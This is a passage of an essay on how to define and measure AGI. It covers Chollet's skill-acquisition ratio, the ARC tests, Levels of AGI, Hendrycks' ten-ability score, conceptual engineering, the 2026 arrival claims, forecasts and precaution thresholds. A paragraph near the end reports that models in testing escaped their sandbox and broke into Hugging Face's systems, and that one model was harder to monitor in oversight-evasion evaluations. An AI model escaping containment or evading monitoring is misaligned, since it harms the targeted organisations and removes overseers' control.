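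Chollet argues that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. A chess program may be unable to learn anything else, and the intelligence behind its play is that of the people who wrote it. Developers often protest that critics said chess required intelligence only until a computer played it well. Chollet thinks this protest confuses the process of intelligence with its product, such as skill at chess.

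Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His full formula has several weights, but its core is a ratio:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what a system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets from practice. A system's intelligence is its average efficiency over some range of tasks.

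Suppose that systems A and B both win 80% of their games at a new puzzle, so a benchmark would rank them equal. Each starts with 10 units of built-in information about the puzzle, but A needs 990 units of practice to reach 80% and B needs only 90. Built-in information and practice therefore total 1,000 units for A and 100 for B. If generalising is equally hard for both, we divide the same number by each total, so B is ten times as efficient. The true gap may be larger, because A has seen so many positions in practice that fewer of those in the test are new to it. A third system, C, also reaches 80% after 90 units of practice, but its designers gave it 910 units of knowledge at the start. Its total is also 1,000, so it is no more efficient than A, even though it needs less practice.

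This redesign keeps the part of the ordinary concept we use when we call a child quick, and it is close to Joscha Bach's demand for systems that learn from far less reading. It leaves out accomplished ability, though people also call someone intelligent for what they can now do, however long they took to learn it. Chollet could agree with Chen and colleagues that a slow learner may end up playing chess as well as a fast one, and still call the fast learner more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

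Chollet's formula is also impractical for measurement. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) notes that it descends from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure, and that both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. No algorithm can calculate this length in general, so Chollet's definition needs a practical substitute.

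### The ARC tests

As a stand-in, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, that Chollet considers nearly innate in people. This lets people and machines be compared on roughly equal prior knowledge, and practice helps less because each puzzle is new.

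Practice helped more than that design suggests, and the ARC Prize foundation has revised the test as systems improved. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the puzzles harder. The winner of its 2025 contest scored 24.03%. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25%, one of four entries above 85%, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

AI systems also solved ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grids with interactive games, within months. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored 0.26%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% when the foundation analysed their errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In September GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score with the adapter that preserves its reasoning, and by December its successor,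 GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, also with the adapter. The best entry in the separate contest scored 72.56%.

The third test comes closer to Chollet's definition than the first two because it counts how many actions a player needs. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. The foundation had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, but Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than this baseline.

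That is strong evidence that Astra learns the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly. It does not settle whether Astra is more efficient than a person in Chollet's sense, because the count leaves out anything learned before the game, while Chollet's ratio is lower the more relevant knowledge a system starts with. Nobody has measured how much of that knowledge a language model gets from its training, or a person from childhood.

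The contest entries raise the same problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose public leaderboard scores were 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. The system tests hypotheses about a game's rules in short bursts of action and writes what it learns into files it can consult later. Frieder did not train it on the test games, but he attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component. Some of those choices probably count as priors in Chollet's sense, like the 910 units in system C.

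The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it uses each test to look for remaining gaps between AI and humans. It warned in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, since the games have fixed rules and goals that the real world lacks. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself. The definition has stayed the same throughout, and replacing a test that no longer shows a gap is reasonable scientific practice. But this practice means that nobody can yet name a score that would count as AGI, which is one thing people want from a measurable definition.

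### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified a different problem. People argue about whether AGI has arrived as if there were a single threshold, when systems differ both in how much they can do and in how well they do it. The paper therefore puts performance and generality on separate axes. Performance is the "depth" of a system's capabilities, or how it compares with people on a given task. Generality is their "breadth", or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level (definitions quoted in Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

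The scale of performance runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, "Superhuman", better than every human. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the standards for the levels in between. A general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. "Emerging" is the level below these, and Morris and colleagues assigned it to the general systems of the time. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow system at the "Virtuoso" level.

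This scheme still measures skill, the quantity Chollet wanted to abandon, though its general tasks include learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues look at what a system can do, not how it does it, and that they treat physical ability as a bonus rather than a requirement for generality. They replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with levels such as "Emerging AGI" and "Expert AGI", much as engineers grade the automation of cars. Two people who disagree about whether a system is "AGI" may still agree about its level.

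Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme has several levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system masters. The objection matters for jagged systems like GPT-6 Astra, because their level depends heavily on which tasks a grader includes and how many of them count as "most".

Morris and colleagues left others to choose the tests. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in May 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. It finds that existing tests do not cover all of these aspects and lack robust comparisons with people. Until tests do both, the levels are more useful for organising an argument about a model than for measuring it.

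### Ten abilities and a percentage

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) supply a list of tests. They object that the criteria for AGI shift whenever machines master something new, and propose a fixed standard under which an AGI must at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. They exclude economic value from the definition because the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent, and the combined expertise of all humanity because no individual has it.

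Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities to decide what to test. Psychologists built this theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. It arranges abilities in three layers, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and equate a score of 100% with AGI.

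| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding to it | 2% | 4% |
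| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find what is odd in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are now old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used them, although much stronger models had appeared since GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition specifies tasks and lets graders use the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may therefore reach different totals for the same model.

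The choice of ten abilities also determines which concept is being measured. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that the list leaves out six physical or sensory domains that psychologists include, among them touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or muscles. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its score for generality, so a system with perfect marks for thinking and none for sensorimotor ability would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total score, whereas Chen and colleagues do not count it as part of intelligence.

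### How to combine the scores

Even people who agree on the abilities and the tests have to decide how to turn ten numbers into one. If system P scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth, its average is 81% and its minimum is 0%. A third method, closer to the "most tasks" of *Levels of AGI*, is to count how many abilities pass some mark, such as 50%. The following table compares system P with system Q, which scores 50% on every ability, and with GPT-4 and GPT-5. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues and are given as a share of the marks available for each ability.

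| System | Average | Minimum | Abilities at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: nine at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% | 9 of 10 |
| Q: ten at 50% | 50% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 5 of 10 |

P scores well above Q on the average but below it on the minimum. Both rules use the same test results but express different ideas of what "general" means, so further testing cannot show which system is more general.

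Averaging a system's scores treats generality as a total amount of ability, so strength in mathematics can make up for a lack of memory. Taking the lowest score treats generality as the absence of gaps, so a system without memory scores low however good it is at mathematics. Counting the areas in which a system passes a set mark treats generality as competence in many areas, regardless of how far each score is above or below the mark.

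Averaging scores across abilities lets a system come close to AGI while lacking one ability entirely. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this problem, noting that a system that scores 90% but can't store long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, an analogy that fits using the lowest score better than averaging.

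Using the minimum would mean that a deaf person, who would do very badly on auditory processing, has almost no general intelligence, which is plainly false. The minimum is also a poor measure of progress, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get 0% although GPT-5 could do far more. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) softens the rule by setting a series of levels, each with a threshold that a system has to reach in every family of abilities. A system can then progress from one level to the next, but a single weak family still holds it back.

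The way Hendrycks and colleagues combine scores does not affect their threshold for AGI, because the threshold is 100% and an average of 100% requires 100% on everything. But they describe someone who scores 100% as a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered every dimension they test, and many well-educated adults would fall short of that. If we lower the threshold so that ordinary educated people pass, the way we combine scores affects who reaches it.

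### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Psychologists can learn a lot about people from short tests because a person's score is also evidence of abilities the test did not measure. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards probably also has a good working memory for other things. A computer can store and reverse a list of any length, but this reveals almost nothing about what else it can do. Chollet's argument about chess also applies to intelligence tests, where a score that would be good evidence of general ability in a person may show only that a machine was prepared for the test.

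The objection also applies to the ten abilities themselves. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on how human test scores vary together, and machine abilities need not group in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies that found many AI capabilities rise together as the computation used in training increases. This suggests that machines may have some kind of general factor, but that factor could reflect the size of the training run more than anything like human intelligence.

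Hendrycks and colleagues answer partly by addressing cheating, deliberate or not. If a company has trained its model on material that resembles the test, evaluators can rephrase the questions or use different ones of the same kind. Their definition is also based on whether a system can do a task, and they usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. These are good precautions against memorised answers.

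They also address systems that succeed by unusual means. They test narrow abilities separately, because strength in one can mask weakness in another, and they call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model without long-term memory may reread an enormous transcript each time, which takes a lot of computation and fails on work that lasts for weeks. A model that recalls facts unreliably may look them up. This answer is convincing when the workaround fails on longer tasks. If the workaround still succeeds, calling it a contortion assumes that only the human way of remembering counts as real memory. Morris and colleagues, who ignore process, would give the model full credit.

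Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the test set-up. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly on simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The low score had partly measured what the model was allowed to remember. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, depending on the reasoning effort testers selected, and at least 96.7% at every setting with the adapter.

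Bennett's general explanation for such cases is that attributing intelligence to software alone is a mistake, because success also depends on the hardware it runs on and the surroundings in which someone judges the result. He would measure how well the whole system adapts with limited resources, and he calls a system an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. ARC Prize takes a modest step in this direction by reporting both of Astra's scores, so readers can see which equipment produced which score.

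Chollet answers the objection by controlling for preparation, using new puzzles that need little prior knowledge. This makes a high score more informative than one on a familiar examination. But the ARC tests may still measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle, a possibility that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises. Psychologists would test this by checking whether the scores predict performance elsewhere. The evidence from Astra is mixed, since it succeeded in the games and had excellent results in mathematics but not in office work.

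## Redefining AGI for safety and policy decisions

People who want to redefine AGI for safety and policy decisions often start from the view that nobody can judge a definition without knowing what it is for. A scientist who finds that GPT-6 Astra is superb at games and mediocre at office work can report both results. A judge deciding whether a contract clause about AGI has come into force needs a yes or a no. An official deciding whether to delay a dangerous model may have to act before anyone can say whether it is AGI.

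Cappelen doubts that philosophers can specify a concept's function, because any word has countless effects and it is hard to say which of them count. Kazankov (2025), in *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, answers that the effects that count are a group's main motive for keeping the word, even if nobody has stated that motive. On this account "AGI" has several functions, since researchers, investors and regulators keep it for different reasons. A group only has to believe that the word has these effects, so it may keep "AGI" for a purpose the word serves badly. Kazankov's account helps identify the word's current functions, but anyone writing a new definition still has to choose which function it should serve.

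### Four functions

J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in Mexico, made that choice openly in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026). The paper is the most explicit attempt so far to apply conceptual engineering to AGI, and it distinguishes four functions a definition might have.

A definition of AGI used for public verdicts has to let independent, competent people settle whether a system qualifies, even when some parties stand to gain from the answer. This requires a test and a threshold that nobody can adjust afterwards. A definition meant as shared vocabulary can be quite vague, because it only has to let people with different aims talk to each other. The researchers who adopted the term in 2002 used it this way, to distinguish their project from work on chess programs.

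Forecasters need a definition tied to measurable trends, so that they can say how fast machines are approaching the threshold and later check their forecasts. A definition meant to trigger precautions should apply while there is still time to prevent harm. It will then sometimes apply to systems that turn out to be harmless, which would be a serious fault in a definition meant for final judgments about systems.

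These demands conflict. People with rival theories of intelligence now share the term, and a threshold exact enough for a court would not fit how some of them use it. Courts and forecasters want the wording to stay the same for years, but a safety official should change it as soon as somebody discovers a new danger. A definition that suits a court can also be useless to forecasters if no measurable trend leads up to its threshold.

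Aguilera Briones designs the concept of AGI for public verdicts on whether it has arrived, arguing that regulation, contractual rights and investment depend on such yes-or-no announcements. Someone who cares more about forecasting or precaution could follow the same procedure but should expect different grades.

### Five criteria for a public verdict

Aguilera Briones grades definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria. A good definition is testable, so that competent people would agree on the result. It requires breadth, either by fixing a wide range of domains before testing or by requiring success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for. It also makes clear whether a system must set its own goals. A definition can get full marks on this criterion whether it requires autonomy or rules it out. It loses marks only if it doesn't address the question, because an evaluator then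 couldn't tell whether a system that waits for prompts qualifies.

The fourth criterion is a precise standard of comparison. "Better than a human" could refer to the median adult, an educated adult or an expert, and each gives a different threshold. The last criterion is stability over time. People may revise the definition, but they should apply the changes only to future tests and keep a record that lets others interpret old results. Aguilera Briones also records who wrote each definition and who certifies the results, but does not grade either.

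The criteria come from Carnap's requirements for explication, which are similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Breadth and the comparison with people keep the new concept similar to the ordinary one. Tests, a stated position on autonomy and a precise comparison make it exact. Stability makes it fruitful, because verdicts given years apart can still be compared. Aguilera Briones keeps it simple by using only three grades and not adding them up.

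Combining a definition's grades into a total would hide the information that an evaluator needs. Suppose that we gave two points for each high grade, one for each partial grade and none for each low grade. A definition with two high and three partial grades would get 7 points, and so would one with three high grades, one partial and one low. If the low grade were for stability, the owner of the second definition could move the threshold after seeing the results, which would make the definition unsuitable for public verdicts, whatever its other grades.

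### Five families of definition

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into five families by what each counts as an achievement, and grades one example from each. The performance family counts success at tasks, and the economic family, represented by OpenAI's 2018 charter, counts work that machines could take over from people. The other three examples are Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition based on ten human abilities, and Chollet's definition based on efficiency in acquiring skills. A sixth position holds that no single definition is available or desirable. Aguilera Briones gives it a low grade for testability and no other grades, because it offers no threshold to assess.

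| Family | Testable | Broad | Clear about autonomy | Precise comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human ability tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill acquisition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
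| No single definition | Low | – | – | – | – |

The economic example gets partial grades throughout because the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be or how much supervision is allowed. *Levels of AGI* is clear about autonomy because it grades autonomy separately from ability. It is only partly testable because it describes what future tests should be like but doesn't supply them.

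No proposal gets a high grade for stability. ARC Prize revised the ARC tests openly and published its reasons, but even they get only a partial grade because scores on the first version can't be compared with scores on the second.

Human ability tests and skill acquisition have identical grades, although one measures a profile of abilities and the other measures how quickly a system learns. A system could pass one and fail the other, so although the criteria can rule out unfit definitions, someone still has to choose among the rest. A high grade for testability means only that other people could repeat the procedure and get the same result, so a memory test designed for people could earn one without measuring memory in a machine.

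### An arrival claim under different definitions

An arrival claim is a public statement that AGI now exists. Aguilera Briones composed an example to show how much the choice of family matters: current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The example paraphrases an argument that was common between 2023 and 2025, and the results below concern the systems of those years.

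The claim that current AI systems are AGI can hold under performance-based definitions if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. However, *Levels of AGI*, which uses such a definition, rated the general systems of its time as "Emerging", well short of what most people mean by AGI. The claim can't be settled under economic definitions without evidence that machines can replace workers across most occupations. It fails under definitions based on human ability tests, because GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. It also fails under definitions based on skill acquisition, because the best entry in the 2025 ARC contest solved only about a quarter of the puzzles.

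The claim is persuasive partly because a well-educated adult sounds like a demanding standard. But that standard can mean either beating such an adult at many tasks or matching one across the whole range of mental abilities. The systems of 2025 could do the first but not the second. The first is easier and is enough to support the claim, but listeners may think the systems have done the second.

A defender of the claim can reply that the harder comparison is unreasonable, because a system that already does most of what an educated adult does for a living shouldn't need a human kind of memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but points out that it is an argument for using one definition rather than another. More test results can't settle that argument, so the defender should make it openly instead of presenting the conclusion as a finding about machines.

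The criticism seems right about the invented claim, but real arguments can be better. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that general intelligence does not require autonomy, so their definition deserves a high grade on this point, where performance-based definitions get a low one. The criticism does apply to their phrase "almost all" of the tasks a person can do, because they leave the reader to decide which tasks those are.

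The example matters because the performance family's low grades are for a definition that Aguilera Briones assembled from phrases that recur in the literature, not for a published one. The other families' examples are real, but Aguilera Briones chose them, devised the criteria and assigned the grades. No second rater has yet applied the rules to check the grades. Aguilera Briones concedes all of this, describes the result as an argument for plausibility, and publishes the scoring rules so that others can try them. Until somebody does, the table is best read as one informed person's judgement of where each definition is vague.

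The evidence is also out of date, since it comes from 2024 and 2025, before contest entries solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This affects the grades less than the verdicts, because a definition does not become clearer about autonomy when a new model passes its tests.

### The announcements of September 2026

When OpenAI released Astra, Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang claimed that AGI had arrived. Brockman said that he personally thought so and added about its arrival, "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), but Brockman left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified.

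OpenAI's phrase would do poorly on the five criteria. "Generally" could mean in every field or on the whole, which are very different standards for a model with uneven abilities. The phrase doesn't specify which humans a system has to outperform, and it drops the charter's requirement that the system be highly autonomous. A public verdict is meant to give people who disagree the same answer, so inviting readers to judge for themselves defeats its purpose. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, Brockman praised Turing for replacing an ill-defined question about intelligence with an operational test, but he did not offer such a test for Astra.

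In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. He was answering a question about whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, a definite test that Fridman had proposed (Fortune, 2026). Huang's September post about Astra did not mention this test, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this would remain "a hypothetical" until somebody did it.

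A third claim, from the advisory firm Forrester, came with a fuller definition. Forrester had predicted that AGI would arrive in four stages, the first between 2026 and 2030, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced that this stage was under way. A first-stage system works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision" and carries out related tasks over several days. This definition is much more testable than anything Huang or Brockman said. But AI researchers have always called a system that works in one domain narrow, so the definition leaves out the generality that the "G" in AGI stands for.

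Since neither Huang nor Brockman had named a test, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that others had proposed. Besides the games and mathematics, the Society lists OpenAI's own figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, with tools allowed. It also includes practical tests, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Society concludes that the results are evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, that nobody has directly tested Astra on others, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

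The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the Society published its comparison. Even if correct, it would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's research progress than of the abilities of the model Brockman was describing. The Society does not strictly follow this rule itself, since it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game.

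Sceptics made the same mistake. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described spending three hours supervising a model while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. He was using GPT-5.6, not Astra. Roytburg's account of Halperin's standard is also inconsistent. She starts with Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult, then illustrates it with a list of tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. The list includes writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do.

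The AGI Society runs a conference and a journal devoted to AGI, so it has reason to want AGI to remain an open scientific question rather than one settled by a company president's announcement. Its list of older tests draws on a survey presented at the 2020 conference on AGI, and another organisation might have given less space to tests from the AGI research community. The scores come from ARC Prize and OpenAI, so the Society's interest is no reason to doubt them.

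Astra also gets a mixed result under the five families. Someone who counts performance at very hard mathematics can already call it AGI, but someone who uses OpenAI's charter needs evidence that Astra can take over most paid work, which its weak results on office tasks do not provide. On skill acquisition, ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up, and Astra came close to a perfect score only with the adapter.

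It is less clear that anything important depended on the verdict. Aguilera Briones expects claims that AGI has arrived to move investment, but Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. Luria said companies tied to OpenAI gained because Astra was the best model available, regardless of what anyone called it. A public verdict is most needed where a law or contract uses the term "AGI" as a trigger, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft no longer did.

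### Forecasts and the wording of the question

Forecasters have a different problem with definitions, because small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when they expected two milestones. The first was high-level machine intelligence, reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second was the full automation of labour, which concerns occupations instead of tasks. Aguilera Briones reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

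Occupations consist mostly of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why they would need another 69 years to be able to do every job. Respondents may have thought of different obstacles when they read "occupation", such as customers who prefer a human nurse or priest. Or they may have had no settled view and been influenced by the wording. In either case, a newspaper could have used the same survey to report that researchers expected AGI by 2047 or by 2116.

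The same survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. This date and the median rest on the same definition and the same answers, but they suit different purposes. Someone planning a career might look at the median, while someone responsible for safety would want to know how soon the milestone had a realistic chance of arriving. The researchers made all these forecasts three years ago, before the results in mathematics and on the ARC tests that now figure in arguments about AGI, so the forecasts are better evidence of the effect of wording than of when AGI will arrive.

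Forecasters can avoid the wording problem by predicting something that economists already measure. Halperin argues that real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would rise if investors expected AI to bring very fast growth. Roytburg reports his rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates, so an economy growing at 10% would have real rates near 10%. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly affected rates. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds have on average fallen by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

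Another survey, which Halperin helped to run, asked members of the public and AI researchers about economic growth rather than AGI. Most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth. People can compare that forecast with actual growth without agreeing on a definition of AGI. But growth is a poor measure of what machines can do, because regulation or slow adoption could limit the economic effects of a very capable system, and a narrow system could have large ones.

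### False alarms and misses

Suppose that a company has to decide whether to hold back a model that may be dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm (holding back a safe model) and *M* the cost of a miss (releasing a dangerous one). Holding the model back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the company pays for a false alarm only if the model was safe. Releasing it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Holding it back is therefore the cheaper choice when

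*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, a model should be held back when its chance of being dangerous is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. A model with a 10% chance of being dangerous should therefore be held back in the first case and released in the second, although the evidence about the model is the same. The calculation assumes that holding the model back prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only some, the threshold is higher.

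At the lower threshold, a sensible precaution turns out to be a false alarm 20 times out of 21. If 21 models each have a 1 in 21 probability of being dangerous, on average one is dangerous and 20 are safe. Holding them all back causes 20 false alarms, and releasing them all causes one miss, which is as bad as the 20 false alarms combined.

A public verdict that was wrong so often would be worthless. When a contract pays one party if AGI has arrived and the other if it has not, a mistake in either direction may do about equal harm, so the probability threshold for declaring AGI should be near 50%. If declaring AGI too early were four times as harmful as declaring it too late, the threshold would be 80%. A definition that is met early enough for precautions will therefore be met too easily for verdicts, so no single definition will suit both.

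A model with a jagged profile can be dangerous in one field long before it is general, so adjusting how sure we must be that a system is AGI is no substitute for changing the definition. Suppose we kept one definition, took precautions when there was a 5% chance that a system met it, and announced AGI when the chance passed 50%. This would work if systems became dangerous at the moment they became AGI. But on the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system with no long-term memory is certainly not AGI, however good it is at breaking into computers. Because the probability that it meets the definition is zero, no choice of confidence level will trigger a precaution in time.

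The difference between verdicts and precautions may also explain an apparent disagreement about Astra. On 6 September, Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) concludes that they read the model differently. That may be right, but they could also have agreed about everything Astra could do. A small chance of serious harm is enough to justify caution but has little bearing on whether AGI has arrived.

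### Rules that name dangerous abilities

If precautions need their own threshold, rule-makers can write one without mentioning AGI. OpenAI's safety rules, for example, set a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. According to Axios, OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release to add safety tests when it determined that the model's abilities *could* reach the threshold, and it limited the most powerful abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

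These precautions came before Brockman's announcement and would have made just as much sense if he had denied that Astra was AGI. Aguilera Briones accepts the point. A definition of AGI has to come first only where a rule, contract or verdict depends on whether a system counts as AGI. Research on deceptive models, human oversight or catastrophic abilities can go ahead without one.

The cybersecurity threshold would score low on breadth, one of the five criteria, because it covers a single field. This is an advantage for a precaution, because the rule can apply before the model has abilities in other fields. The threshold does well on autonomy, which it mentions explicitly. It also describes what the model can do to a computer system, so evaluators don't have to decide which humans to compare the model with. "Potentially" and "well-protected" are still vague, so evaluators may disagree about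 a particular model, but their disagreement will be about the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

A list of dangerous abilities covers only the dangers people have thought of. It may also miss dangers that depend more on how a model behaves than on what it can do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped from their sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs safely, and had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. Rule-makers can add poor monitorability to the list, like any other hazard, once they know about it, and the term "AGI" would not have led them to look for it.

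The case for a broader trigger is stronger when the harm comes from many abilities together. If machines could take over most paid work, governments might need to change taxes and welfare even though no single ability was dangerous. A rule for that situation would have to cover a wide range of abilities, so the charter's definition would be a better starting point than a list of hazards. But the rule would also have to specify the occupations, the quality of the work and the cost, and it could then refer to the share of work that machines can do instead of to "AGI".

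## Introducing new terms alongside or in place of AGI

If a court and a safety official can't use the same definition of AGI, they could use different words. Chalmers's general view, concept pluralism, supports this. He thinks most philosophical words have several concepts near them, suited to different roles, and that philosophers should spell out the roles and look for the concept that best fills each one. He therefore prefers adding concepts to replacing them. Even if Haslanger's concept of a woman serves justice better than a biological one, doctors may still need the biological one. Some concepts are so inconsistent, imprecise or immoral that people would be better off without them, but he thinks these are fairly rare.

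A new term avoids confusion and the charge of changing the subject. Its meaning is also easier to control because, unlike someone who redefines "intelligence", the person who coins it doesn't have to contend with millions of speakers who defer to one another about what the word means.

On the other hand, nobody yet has a reason to care about a new term. When Chalmers and Andy Clark argued in 1998 that entries in a man's notebook can be among his beliefs, they could have called the entries "e-beliefs". They kept the old word partly because they thought it already applied, and partly because "belief" has a central role in explaining what people do and they wanted the notebook to share that role. Adding a qualifier to an existing term can be a compromise. "Access consciousness" and "minimal AGI" each keep some of the standing of the original term while marking a difference from it.

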